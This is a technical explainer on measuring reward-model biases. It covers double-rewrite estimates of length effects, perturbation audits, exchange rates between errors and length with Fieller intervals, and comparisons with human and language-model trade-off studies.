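The algebra is short. Let w be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and let z stand for whatever the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic. Let v stand for everything it may disturb, such as typos and formatting. Suppose the score is f(w, z) + g(v). The original is long and has v₀, the first rewrite has v₁ and the second has v₂. The two ways of estimating the effect of length give

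one rewrite: f(1, z) − f(0, z) + g(v₀) − g(v₁)

two rewrites: f(1, z) − f(0, z) + g(v₂) − g(v₁).

The effect of length is f(1, z) − f(0, z), and the rest of the measured score difference is error. With one rewrite, the error is the score gap between untidy and tidy text, and using more answers doesn't remove it. With two rewrites, the rewriter produces both v₁ and v₂, so the error averages to zero if they follow the same distribution.

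For a short original the order reverses, so the estimate is the score of the first rewrite minus that of the second. Averaging the estimates separately over long and short originals gives the effect of length within each group. RATE reports both effects, along with an overall average weighted by each group's share of the data.

Three of Reber and colleagues' examples show what the second rewrite can do. The scores come from ArmoRM, an open reward model that combines 19 objectives.

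| Attribute tested | Original answer | Original score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Short explanation of why shaking your limbs after a stretch feels good | 0.11335 | 0.12670 | 0.13770 | +0.01335 | −0.01100 |
| Opening with a vowel | Film review with an opening vowel and many typos | 0.06417 | 0.09607 | 0.09502 | −0.03190 | −0.00105 |
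| Helpfulness | Helpful summary of treatments for anxiety | 0.16432 | 0.04699 | 0.03975 | +0.11733 | −0.00724 |

In the stretching example, the longer rewrite beats the original, so a single rewrite suggests that length helps. But the score rises again when GPT-4o shortens its own text, so comparing the two rewrites suggests that length hurts. In a random sample of eight answers from ELI5, a dataset of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", the second rewrite shrinks the average effect but doesn't reverse it. With one rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight cases, by 0.019 on average. With two, it scores higher in five of the eight, by 0.002 on average. Eight answers are far too few to estimate ArmoRM's length effect, but they show how much of an apparent effect can come from tidying.

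The vowel example, one of the validation tests, changes whether a review opens with a vowel, which shouldn't matter to anyone. GPT-4o also corrected typos when it changed the opening, so the single rewrite makes opening with a vowel look harmful. The second rewrite removes nearly all of that apparent effect.

### Where the cancellation fails

Reber and colleagues prove that their estimates are unbiased if the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if the effect of those changes on the score is additive with the effect of the attribute. They present these as sufficient conditions, to show that imperfect rewrites can work at all.

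In the anxiety example, the first assumption fails. GPT-4o made the summary unhelpful by reducing it to "There are pills and talking." When told to make this helpful again, it asked for more details, because it could not restore the lost information without seeing the original prompt. With two rewrites, helpfulness appears to slightly lower ArmoRM's score, which is much less believable than the result from one rewrite. Rewriting for length can cause a milder version of this problem, because shortening an answer may delete a fact that lengthening replaces with filler.

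If the second assumption fails, RATE still estimates an effect, but for a different kind of text than the originals. Suppose extra length helps a tidy answer and hurts a sloppy one. Both rewrites are tidy, so RATE would estimate the effect for tidy answers even if most of the originals were sloppy.

Someone also has to read the edits, because GPT-4o sometimes answered a question that it was supposed to rewrite. When told to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes so that they are "the same size", and then to change it back, it produced "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues also warn that language models with safety training are reluctant to make text less helpful. The method is cheap, though, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

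### What RATE found

On the film reviews described above, the naive estimate of length's effect grew with the correlation between length and sentiment, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero. This is good evidence for RATE because the true effect is known to be near zero.

A second test used 5,148 answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness, complexity and other qualities. As Reber and colleagues made helpfulness and complexity more correlated, the naive effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's score rose, while the RATE estimate stayed nearly constant. This is weaker evidence, since a method with a constant bias would also give constant estimates. Estimates from single rewrites were nearly as stable.

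Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to three open reward models. For FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, the naive method overstated the reward for length. They conclude that earlier reports may have exaggerated this model's length bias, though some bias remained after the correction. OffsetBias-RM-8B, which its developers designed to remove several biases from FsfairX, no longer favoured length but had begun to penalise complexity. ArmoRM had little length bias and did not penalise complexity. Fixing the direction of the score for one attribute can evidently make it wrong for another, so a developer who corrects a reward model for length needs to repeat the checks on the other attributes.

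### Ten changes that should not matter

Some changes should not affect which of two answers is better, and *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 reward models on ten of them. Five apply to the prompt: quotation marks for emphasis, odd spacing around punctuation, a random username, a random web link, and typing errors. The other five apply to the answers.

For each RM-Bench pair, they calculated the probability that the logit model gives to the preferred answer, before and after the change. Their effect size is a paired Cohen's d, which is the average fall in this probability divided by the standard deviation of the falls. They used a sign-flip test to get the p-value. Their results for changes to the answers on the chat questions are as follows.

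| Change to the answers | Models with a significant fall (p < 0.05) | Median effect size | Largest effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer, more detailed version | 4 of 26 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Markdown structure | 9 of 26 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Synonyms for key words | 20 of 26 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Translation into another language | 22 of 26 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Translation with expansion and Markdown | 11 of 26 | 0.14 | 0.70 |

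Changes to the prompt were generally less harmful, although adding a random web link significantly lowered the confidence of 13 of the 26 models. For OffsetBias-RM-8B, the link had an effect size of 0.53. Mathematics and code questions were much less affected than chat and safety questions.

Testing 26 models on 10 changes gives 260 tests, so about 13 would reach p < 0.05 by chance if none of the changes had any effect. Zang and colleagues address this with a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported effects. The basic procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. It counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as real. Their version relaxes the threshold for groups of tests in which real effects seem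 more common. Even without this correction, the counts for synonyms and translation are too high for chance to explain.

The low count for length doesn't show that the reward model ignores length, because the test changes both answers and checks only whether their ranking is disturbed. If a reward model adds 0.01 for every word and the perturbation adds 100 words to both answers, each score rises by 1 and the gap stays the same. The test would detect nothing, even though the model has a large length bonus. Checking the sign requires editing one answer and comparing its score with the score of the original version.

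The test also counts only falls in confidence. The confidence of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B rose with longer answers, giving an effect size of −0.38, and rose further with Markdown, to −0.49. This is not a problem by Zang and colleagues' definition, but it would be for anyone who wanted a model that ignores formatting.

Zang and colleagues also took five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk, and used each to train one language model on clean data and another on perturbed data. GPT-5, instructed to ignore style, then compared the two language models. The higher the reward model's risk, the less often the language model trained on perturbed data won, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Choosing reward models from the two ends of the risk range tends to make the correlation stronger than it would be across all 26.

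### Reading the sign from inside the network

Inspecting the internal calculations of an open reward model is another possible shortcut. The final score is a weighted sum of numbers in the last layer, and each of those numbers is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network. A developer can therefore divide any score exactly among those parts, a method called linear attribution. If the part with the largest share responds to length, the developer might conclude that length drives the score.

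Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, tested whether these shares predict how the score changes when someone intervenes on the model. He used activation patching, which meant running the model on the preferred answer in a pair but replacing one part's output with the output that part produced for the rejected answer. The change in the score measures how much the model depends on that part. He repeated this for all 64 parts of two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM, and compared the ranking of the changes with the ranking of the shares.

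| Type of pair | Rank correlation, Skywork | Rank correlation, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.45 | −0.28 |
| Correctness | −0.26 | +0.13 |
| Safety | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| Mean | −0.26 | −0.03 |

On the helpfulness pair, the late layers of Skywork had the largest shares, but patching them hardly changed the score. The largest effect came from the first layer, where patching one part moved the score by 30 points. Nadaf suggests that other parts of the network can compensate for a patched late layer, but nothing can replace the early processing that everything else depends on. Each correlation comes from a single pair of answers, so the values could change substantially with more data. Even so, a developer can't assume that a layer with a large share has a large effect on the score.

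Nadaf's other results suggest that even changing a model's activations can affect the score in the opposite way from editing the text. He extracted a "verbosity" direction from Skywork's activations, and adding it raised the score, with a slope of +0.91. But when he compared longer and shorter texts, Skywork scored the shorter ones higher (Cohen's d = −1.13), although he had only three pairs, too few to establish the sign. The directions for confidence and for hedging also both raised Skywork's score, even though the two attributes are close to opposites. Perhaps all the directions partly capture some broader quality of the text. Until someone separates that quality out, editing the answer is the safer test.

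### When the right sign depends on the prompt

Extra length may improve an essay but spoil a one-word answer, so a reward model that handled both correctly could show no average effect of length. Suppose a test set has 400 essay prompts, where adding 100 words of detail raises each score by 0.3, and 100 prompts that ask for a single word, where the same edit lowers each score by 1.2. Scores rise by a total of 120 points on the essays and fall by 120 on the one-word answers, so the average effect is zero.

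A reward model that adds 0.3 for a longer answer on every prompt has a positive average effect, which a developer thinking mainly of essays might accept. But the model is wrong on every prompt that asks for one word. Reporting results for essay prompts and one-word prompts separately reveals the error, provided the developer defined the groups before looking at the scores. Otherwise, the developer could keep trying groupings until the sign looks right in one of them.

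The right direction also depends on the starting length. Adding 100 words to a 50-word explanation of photosynthesis may complete it, while adding 100 words to a 600-word one may only repeat it. RATE treats length as binary, long or short, and its separate averages for long and short originals can reveal some of this difference. A fuller check would edit the same answer to several lengths and look for the length at which the score starts to fall. If the score keeps rising past the length readers would want, it moves the right way for short answers and the wrong way for long ones.

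For some prompts, nobody can say which way the score should move. People who ask for travel advice, for example, differ in how much detail they want, so a developer has no basis for failing a reward model whether added detail raises or lowers the score. Such prompts are better left out of the pass rate, but the change in score is still worth reporting.

### The right sign and almost no penalty

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical advice, includes a placebo edit and illustrates what a sign check can miss. A language model checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted sum of the criteria the answer met, not the output of a model trained on preferences. Sign checks work the same way on this kind of reward because they need only a score for each version of the answer.

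The researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the average change in reward. They did the same for a revised reward that groups the criteria. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care.

| Edit | Expected direction | Change in the summed reward | Change in the grouped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
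| Paraphrase with the same meaning | None | about +1 | about +1 |
| Name a specific item without analysing it | None | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | None | −0.4 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | Down | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | Down | −0.9 | −2.2 |

The score change from the paraphrase roughly indicates how large a change must be to matter. Naming an item raises the score by 7.3, far more than the paraphrase does. Recommending a needless test raises it by 0.3, well below the paraphrase's change, so such tests seem to have no meaningful effect on the summed reward.

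Deleting the key advice lowers the summed reward, as it should, so a check of only the average's sign would count this as a pass. But the penalty is no larger than the effect of a paraphrase, and is one-eighth of the gain from naming an item. If rewriting itself adds about a point to every edited answer, the penalty is closer to 1.9 and the gain closer to 6.3, so the gain is still more than three times the penalty. Either way, an answer that replaces the advice the patient most needs with a mention of a specific item scores higher than the original.

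## Checking the relative size: how much of one attribute offsets another?

In the medical study, naming a specific item raised the summed reward about eight times as much as deleting the key advice lowered it. A ratio check compares an exchange rate like this with a standard written beforehand, for example that one factual error should count as much as 1,000 extra words.

Suppose a developer is testing the reward model from the first section called fit 2, which gives an answer the score −0.4e − 0.2L, where e is the number of errors and L is the length in hundreds of words. The developer can't see this formula and can only submit answers and read their scores. Under the formula, one more error lowers the score as much as 200 more words. The developer can find this rate by making two edits, running a regression, or searching for a tie.

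### Two edits and a division

The developer first introduces one error into each of a set of correct answers, which lowers the average score by 0.4. Adding 100 words of padding to the same original answers lowers the average by 0.2. At that rate, one error lowers the score as much as 200 words of padding. The developer's standard was 1,000 words, so the model's penalty for an error, relative to its penalty for padding, is one-fifth of what it should be.

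Both edits need the same controls as a sign check, placebo edits and double rewriting, because side effects carry over into the ratio. If the language model that adds the padding also tidies the formatting, and the tidying raises the score by 0.1, then the padding appears to lower the score by only 0.1 and the rate comes out at 400 words. Reber and colleagues estimate the effects of different attributes on the same reward model in the same score units, so a developer who already has two such estimates can get the rate by dividing one by the other.

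Estimates of how many extra words offset one error can depend on whether effects are averaged across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose an error lowers the reward by 0.4 on each of three prompts, while 100 extra words lower it by 0.38, 0.20 and 0.02. One error is then equivalent to 105, 200 and 2,000 extra words on the three prompts, an average of 768. Averaging the effects first gives 0.4/0.2 = 2, or 200 words. The third prompt dominates the average of the rates only because length barely affects the reward there. It is usually better to average the effects first, and to report prompts separately if their rates really differ.

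### A regression on score gaps

Editing is unnecessary if there are already several answers to each prompt and someone has counted the errors and words in them. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, write Δs for the gap in score, Δe for the gap in errors and ΔL for the gap in length, and fit

Δs = β_e·Δe + β_L·ΔL + residual.

The equation has no constant because swapping the two answers must reverse the sign of every term. In the first section, answer A has one error fewer and 400 more words than answer B, and scores 0.4 lower, so −β_e + 4β_L = −0.4. Suppose an answer C has no errors and 300 words, and scores −0.6. It has one error fewer than B at the same length and scores 0.4 higher, so β_e = −0.4. Substituting this into the first equation gives β_L = −0.2, so one error fewer again offsets 200 extra words.

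Real scores depend on much more than errors and length, so no two coefficients fit every pair exactly. Least squares picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared residuals. The developer can see the scores, so a logit model is unnecessary. Converting the scores to choices would discard information and could make the fit fail. A reward model always ranks the same two answers the same way, and if some weighting of the attributes predicts every ranking, the logit coefficients grow without limit, a problem called perfect separation. This happened in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), an experiment in which language models could give up points in a game for a described pleasure.

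The developer can also make the exchange rate a parameter of the equation, by fitting

Δs = β_L·(ΔL + v·Δe),

where v is the rate. Economists call the equivalent step for choice models "estimating in willingness-to-pay space", and some treat it as a different model with its own merits. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, shows that it is the same model rewritten, as long as the coefficients don't vary randomly between people. Both versions give the same fit, the same rate and the same standard error.

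Regression takes little work, but attributes left out of it can distort either coefficient, and therefore the estimated trade-off rate. The estimate is also imprecise when better responses are nearly always longer.

### Searching for a tie

We can find the indifference point directly by varying the length of a corrected answer until it ties with the original. Under fit 2, a 500-word answer with one error scores −1.4, and a corrected version of the same length scores −1.0. With 500 extra words, the corrected version scores −2.0 and loses. With 250 it scores −1.5 and still loses, but with 125 it scores −1.25 and wins. The tie therefore lies between 125 and 250 extra words. Each further step halves the range, and ten halvings narrow a range of 1,000 words to about one.

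In practice no rewriter can add exactly 187 neutral words. So a developer would produce several versions at each of perhaps six lengths, average the scores at each length, and interpolate between the two lengths where the higher-scoring response changes.

Halving the range assumes that the score always rises or always falls as the answer gets longer. If the score rises and then falls, there may be two ties, and the search will report whichever it reaches. There may also be no tie. Fit 1 adds 0.2 points per 100 words, so lengthening the corrected answer only increases its lead. A tie would require cutting 250 words from it, which is impossible if the answer is 200 words long. In that case, the result to report is that no tie exists within the range tested.

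### Units and starting points

"One error" is a usable unit only if the errors are comparable. If a wrong drug dose and a wrong middle initial each count as one error, the average rate won't be accurate for either. The rate also depends on whether length is measured in words or tokens. Some software also standardises attributes, dividing each by its standard deviation before fitting, which is easy to miss. If the standardised coefficients are −0.3 for errors and −0.1 for length, their ratio is 3. But if the standard deviations are 0.5 errors and 150 words, the rate is (0.3/0.5)/(0.1/150), or 900 words per error.

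Even in fixed units, a single rate describes the whole reward model only if the score is linear. The curved score from the first section, for example, subtracts 1 point per error and 0.01L² for length.

| Length of the original answer | Local rate, words per error | Extra words at which removing one error leads to a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 5,000 | 905 |
| 500 words | 1,000 | 618 |
| 2,000 words | 250 | 236 |

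The local rate varies by a factor of 20 over this range, and the tie varies by a factor of about 4. A linear regression on such a model would give a figure somewhere among these, depending mostly on how long the answers in the dataset are. Hess makes the same point about money. In his example, a minute saved is worth 0.2 at the margin, but with a logarithmic cost term, saving 30 minutes is worth 8.2 rather than 30 × 0.2 = 6.

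The exchange rate can also depend on the direction of the change. Under the curved score, the entire length of a 500-word answer lowers the score by only 0.25 points, so no amount of cutting can make up for the point lost by adding an error, although removing an error does offset 618 extra words. People's trade-offs can be similarly asymmetric. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), participants weighed accuracy against enjoyment when dividing tasks between people and AI. Fitting separate slopes for positive and negative values of the enjoyment measure gave different exchange rates.

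The attributes may also interact. For example, an error may lower the score less in a long answer, where it is a smaller part of the whole. Scoring four versions of one answer (short and long, each with and without the error) is enough to detect this.

| | No error | One error | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 words | −0.30 | −1.18 | 0.88 |
| 700 words | −0.70 | −1.42 | 0.72 |
| Cost of 400 extra words | 0.40 | 0.24 | |

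The two figures in the last column would be equal if there were no interaction between errors and length. Starting from the short, correct answer, an error lowers the score as much as 880 extra words. Starting from the long answer that already contains an error, the error is equivalent to 1,200 words. *Preference Measurement*, a textbook chapter on how marketing researchers estimate such weights, explains that leaving the interaction out of the model would bias the separate coefficients, because they would absorb its effect.

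A usable result therefore includes the kind of prompt, the starting answer and the size of the change, as in "on explanatory questions, removing one minor factual error from a 500-word answer offsets 618 extra words". Hess recommends using a similar reference point for willingness to pay, and notes that the value at that point generally differs from the average over a sample.

### How uncertain is a ratio?

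Let a be the estimated effect of one error on the score and b the effect of 100 words, with variances V_a and V_b and covariance C. The usual standard error for r = a/b comes from the delta method, which treats the ratio as a straight line near the estimates:

Var(r) ≈ (V_a − 2rC + r²V_b) / b².

Because b² is in the denominator, the variance becomes very large as the length effect approaches zero. Suppose each effect comes from 200 prompts and has a standard error of 0.06, and the two are uncorrelated. For fit 2, where the estimate is 200 words, the formula gives a standard error of 67 words and a 95% interval of about 70 to 330 words.

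That interval is symmetric, but the uncertainty isn't. If the true length effect is a little weaker than the estimate, the rate rises a lot, while a slightly stronger effect lowers it only a little. The statistician Edgar Fieller found a way round this that avoids dividing. If the true rate is r₀, then a − r₀b should be zero apart from sampling error. For the designer's standard, r₀ is 10 (in hundreds of words), and a − 10b is −0.4 + 2.0 = 1.6. Its standard error is 0.60, so the standard is 2.7 standard errors away and the developer can reject it. Fieller's interval contains every rate that this test does not reject, meaning every r with

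(a − rb)² ≤ 1.96² · (V_a − 2rC + r²V_b).

The interval has two finite ends only if b is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. In the table, the standard errors are all 0.06 and only the effects vary.

| Effect of one error | Effect of 100 words | Rate in words | Delta-method 95% interval | Fieller 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.2 | 200 | 70 to 330 | 110 to 500 |
| −0.4 | −0.05 | 800 | −1,100 to 2,700 | above 220, or below −580 |
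| −0.1 | −0.05 | 200 | −330 to 730 | any value |

The second row has a split range because the length effect could be negative, zero or positive. If it is slightly negative, an error counts as much as at least 220 extra words. If it is zero, no amount of padding counts as much as an error, and if it is positive, the rate is negative. The delta method doesn't produce this split, and it wrongly includes rates near zero, which would mean that errors hardly matter. In the third row, neither effect is distinguishable from zero, so the data don't constrain their ratio. The split range for a correlation of 0.99 in the second section is also a Fieller interval. At a correlation of 0.9, where the Fieller interval ran from 1.1 to 38, the delta method would have given −0.5 to 6.5.

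Inverting the ratio sometimes helps. In the second row, 100 extra words lower the score as much as 0.125 errors, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.45. The information is the same, but the interval is now finite because the error effect is well measured. The interval includes the designer's value of 0.1, so we can't yet tell whether the model passes. Using more prompts would narrow the interval, and so would adding 400 words instead of 100, if the score is close to linear over that range.

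Many researchers estimate the uncertainty in a ratio by simulation or resampling instead of a formula. Hess advises against computing standard errors of ratios from simulated coefficients, because the result depends on how the analyst wrote the model. Likelihood-based intervals avoid this problem. For a reward model, resampling whole prompts and reporting percentiles is a reasonable check, but the standard deviation of the resampled ratios can be meaningless because a few near-zero denominators may account for most of it.

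### Getting the same number from people

If the standard is what people want rather than a figure the designer chose, someone has to measure people's exchange rate as well as the reward model's. The cleanest way is to show people the same pairs that the reward model scores.

Suppose each prompt comes with nine versions of an answer: zero, one or two errors, each at 200, 400 or 800 words. This set is a full factorial design because it contains every combination. The design ensures that the number of errors is uncorrelated with length, which isn't guaranteed in ordinary preference data. Marketing researchers use such designs in conjoint analysis, which estimates how much customers value each feature of a product from their choices between whole products. Four attributes at three levels each would require 81 versions, so these researchers often use a fractional design, a subset chosen to keep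 the attributes uncorrelated.

*Preference Measurement* describes two ways the study design can affect the result. An attribute tends to look more important when the researcher splits it into more levels. The range of levels can also act as an anchor, so it is worth repeating the study with a different range, such as lengths of 100 to 400 words, to check that the rate holds.

The next step is to fit a logit model to people's choices and a linear regression to the reward model's scores, then compare the ratio of the two attributes' coefficients in each. Comparing the coefficients themselves would be misleading, because noise in people's choices shrinks all the logit coefficients by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

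| | Coefficient on errors | Coefficient on 100 words | Words per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.5 | −0.05 | 1,000 |
| Reward model X | −2.0 | −0.2 | 1,000 |
| Reward model Y | −0.5 | −0.25 | 200 |

Model X's trade-off between errors and length matches people's, even though its penalty for errors is four times theirs. Model Y has the right coefficient on errors but the wrong trade-off, because saving 200 words is enough to offset an error in its scores. The estimate of the human trade-off still depends on the logit model's assumptions about noise in people's choices, which can be wrong in ways that do not cancel out in the ratio.

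This check needs a moderate amount of data. Suppose every pair differs by one error and 400 words, and the more accurate answer is the longer one half the time. With 2,000 choices, the standard errors of the human coefficients would be about 0.045 and 0.011, and Fieller's interval for the rate would run from 660 to 1,810 words per error. That is narrow enough to distinguish people's rate from model Y's, but not to distinguish a rate of 1,000 words from one of 1,500.

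Ordinary labels depend on both how much people mind errors and how many they notice. Showing some labellers the answers with the errors marked and others the plain text would separate the two, because labels on the marked version would measure only how much people mind errors.

Asking people directly how many words an error is worth can produce unstable answers, though it would be quicker. *Preference Measurement* describes a 2003 experiment in which Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked people whether they would pay a price taken from their own Social Security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. People with higher numbers tended to state higher amounts, although people still offered more for more of a good. A 2012 replication by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found a much less robust effect. If the original result holds even partly, it is also a reason to be cautious about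 the dollar prices that Whitfill and Slocum collected.

### Kilometres per crash

The fullest example of a ratio check is *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), which examined reward functions from published research on teaching cars to drive by reinforcement learning. These functions were handwritten formulas that, for example, add points for progress and subtract them for collisions. For nine of them, Knox and colleagues could calculate the total reward for three simple trips: one that succeeds, one that ends in a crash halfway, and one in which the car stays parked.

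They first checked whether the reward functions ranked outcomes in the right order. Staying parked is surely better than a drive that is certain to end in a collision, but seven of the nine functions gave the drive more reward.

For the other two they calculated an indifference point. If a trip succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash, driving and staying parked tie when

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash),

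where G is the total reward. Suppose success on a 1 km trip earns 10 points, parking 0 and a crash −90. The tie comes at p = 0.9, or nine successful trips per crash. Counting the half kilometre driven before the crash, that is one collision every 9.5 km. Any car that crashes less often than this earns more by driving than by staying parked.

Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers travel per police-reported collision, to use as a human standard. Their lowest benchmark was a legally drunk driver aged 16 or 17. Even the most cautious of the nine functions would favour driving by a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as that driver. The benchmark is rough, since it multiplies teenagers' crash rate by an estimated 37 to account for alcohol, but an error in that estimate could hardly explain a factor of 2,000. One of the nine functions was for a racing game, so real-world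 safety is not a fair standard for it.

If a realistic crash penalty would teach a system that is still learning to drive never to move, Knox and colleagues say the penalty can start low and rise to its true weight as the driving improves, provided that the designer keeps this temporary reduction separate from the true reward. All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car behaved acceptably. This may help explain why the rates were so far off, because such tuning never requires anyone to decide how bad a crash is.

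Knox and colleagues tested no learned reward model, though they note that the same checks apply to one after training.

### What language models charge for an hour's wait

Two later studies estimated the monetary value of trade-offs made by language models acting as assistants. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) told six models to decide for a user whether to accept money for an inconvenience, such as waiting longer for an appointment. They varied the payment from €0.10 to €1,000 in 100 steps, asked five times at each step, and fitted a logistic curve to the yes and no answers. They took the price of the inconvenience to be the payment at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's indifference point, estimated from noisy choices instead of scores.

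The prices for a 60-minute wait ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The bootstrap standard deviations were mostly below a tenth of the price, but small changes to the prompt shifted the prices much more. GPT-4o's price fell from €5.32 to €2.49 when the request was in the first person, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from €0.96 in English to more than €1,000 in Chinese. A narrow interval for one wording therefore shows little about the rate in general, and the same would be true of a reward model tested with only one way of adding words.

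Their data also contain two patterns that make a search for a single tie fail and that a fitted logistic curve smooths over. Some models tended to turn down round sums such as €10 or €100 while accepting amounts close to them. Every model, in at least one scenario, undervalued or refused money offered for no inconvenience.

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) used the regression approach in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* They gave three language models 240 choices between two hotel rooms that differed in price and six other attributes, fitted a logit model to the choices, and divided each coefficient by the one on price. The human figures used for comparison come from an earlier study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel. All amounts are in Hong Kong dollars per night.

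| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view instead of city view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

All three models got every sign right, but most of the sizes were far from the guests'. Dividing by the price coefficient matters because a larger coefficient on an attribute doesn't always mean a higher willingness to pay for it. Gemini's coefficient on club access was five times Llama's (9.94 against 1.94), but its willingness to pay for access was less than half of Llama's because its choices depended much more on price.

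Part of the gap comes from the prompt's wording. It described the club's breakfasts and cocktails at some length, and when Reusens and colleagues cut that description, Llama's figure fell from 1,874 to 864. They use the human values to help interpret the results, not as the correct answer, which seems right because the guests and the models were given different text.

The study also contains real cases where the price coefficient, as the denominator, caused problems. When the prompt said that an employer was paying, price hardly affected Gemini's choices, and its implied willingness to pay for club access rose to HK$92,562 a night. Adding three examples of expensive past bookings made the price coefficient positive, so every willingness to pay came out negative, and Reusens and colleagues left those estimates out. For a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, so they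 again had perfect separation and could not estimate a rate.

Both studies infer trade-offs from the choices of finished language models. Even where a model's training included a reward model, its choices also reflect the rest of its training and the prompt, so neither study measures how much of one attribute offsets another in a reward model.

### Weights for judges

Developers also use language models as judges of which of two answers is better, which is closer to a reward model's job. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 such judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate attributes such as correctness and level of detail. They fitted a logit model that predicts each judge's overall choices from its attribute judgments.

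The judges mostly agreed on the attributes. When two judges picked different winners, they still gave the same attribute judgments 86% of the time on average, excluding two judges with a severe bias towards one position. They differed more in how they weighted the attributes, with an average correlation of 0.61 between two judges' weights. These differences are unlikely to be noise, because refitting a judge on another half of the data gave nearly the same weights, with a reliability of at least 0.91. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, gave empathy more weight than correctness.

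Cao and colleagues also fitted weights to the reference labels and compared them with the weights of four of the judges by cosine similarity. This measure ignores the overall size of the weights, so it compares all the ratios at once. The similarities ranged from 0.51 to 0.70, where 1 would mean identical proportions. Giving the smallest judge a written list of criteria raised its agreement with the labels from 63.8% to 66.8%, but moved its trade-offs further from those in the labels, lowering the similarity from 0.59 to 0.54.

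This is an incomplete check of the ratios. The attribute judgments record which answer has more of an attribute but not how much more, so the weights can't be used to calculate how many words offset one error. The cosine similarity across 87 weights can also be high even if one ratio is badly wrong. The reference labels mix human choices with AI preferences and benchmark answers. Seven people rated 23 cases, but that is far too few to fit human weights.

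An earlier comparison with people also doesn't measure exchange rates, but for a different reason. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) scored 13 factors by how often the preferred text had more of each, minus how often it had less, as a share of all pairs. It then correlated people's scores with those of eight language models. The best model reached 0.82 when judging answers, but no model exceeded 0.29 when writing them. However, a factor that decides many pairs by a small margin scores as high as one that decides them by a large margin. The scores also don't hold other factors fixed, so if longer summaries are more complete, a preference for completeness raises the score for length. Two people who agree perfectly on this measure could still disagree about whether an error offsets 200 words or 1,000.

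### The missing comparison

None of these studies of cars, assistants and judges tested a reward model trained on preferences. A limited search of preprints found no study comparing such a model's exchange rate between two attributes with people's. One may exist, but it is not prominent.

The regression by Revel and colleagues comes closest to checking the size of a trade-off. Their OpenAssistant reward model was trained on human choices, and the regression gives harmlessness 2.6 times the weight of eloquence. But they measured agreement with people by how often the model ranked the chosen answer first, which was 74% of the time. As with fit 2, we can't tell from that figure whether the 2.6 is right.

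A logit model fitted to the 160,800 human choices in their dataset, HH-RLHF, would have given a human ratio to compare with 2.6. GPT-4 Turbo had already labelled the answers for both features. The model would have had the weaknesses of any regression on unedited text, including possible bias from features that nobody listed, but these would have affected both ratios in similar ways.

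## When the logit's assumption about noise is wrong

A human ratio fitted to the choices in HH-RLHF would be a fair standard only if the logit's assumption about choice noise is correct. Real noise may follow a different curve or be larger for some comparisons than for others, and some labels may be random. The same problems affect the reward model, since developers train it with the same formula.

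Suppose all labellers share the intended utility from the first section, −1.0e − 0.1L. The correct ratio is then 10, or 1,000 words per error, and any other result comes from noise rather than from differences in what labellers want.

### Why a wrong curve can leave the ratio alone

Let x be the list of attribute gaps between answers A and B, and β the list of true coefficients, so that the utility gap is β·x. People choose A with probability G(β·x), where G is some rising curve. The developer doesn't know G and fits σ(b·x) instead. With unlimited data, the fitted b satisfies the condition from the first section, that predicted and actual choices agree on average for each attribute:

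E[x · G(β·x)] = E[x · σ(b·x)].

Now suppose that the attribute gaps are Gaussian, with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Stein's lemma says that for any smooth function h,

E[x · h(β·x)] = Σβ · E[h′(β·x)].

For a single standard normal variable this is integration by parts, because the derivative of the density φ(x) is −xφ(x). Applying the lemma to both sides of the first equation gives

Σβ · E[G′(β·x)] = Σb · E[σ′(b·x)].

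Both expectations are positive numbers. Σ cancels as long as no attribute gap is an exact combination of the others, which leaves

b = β · E[G′(β·x)] / E[σ′(b·x)].

The wrong curve multiplies every coefficient by the same positive number, so all the signs and ratios are correct.

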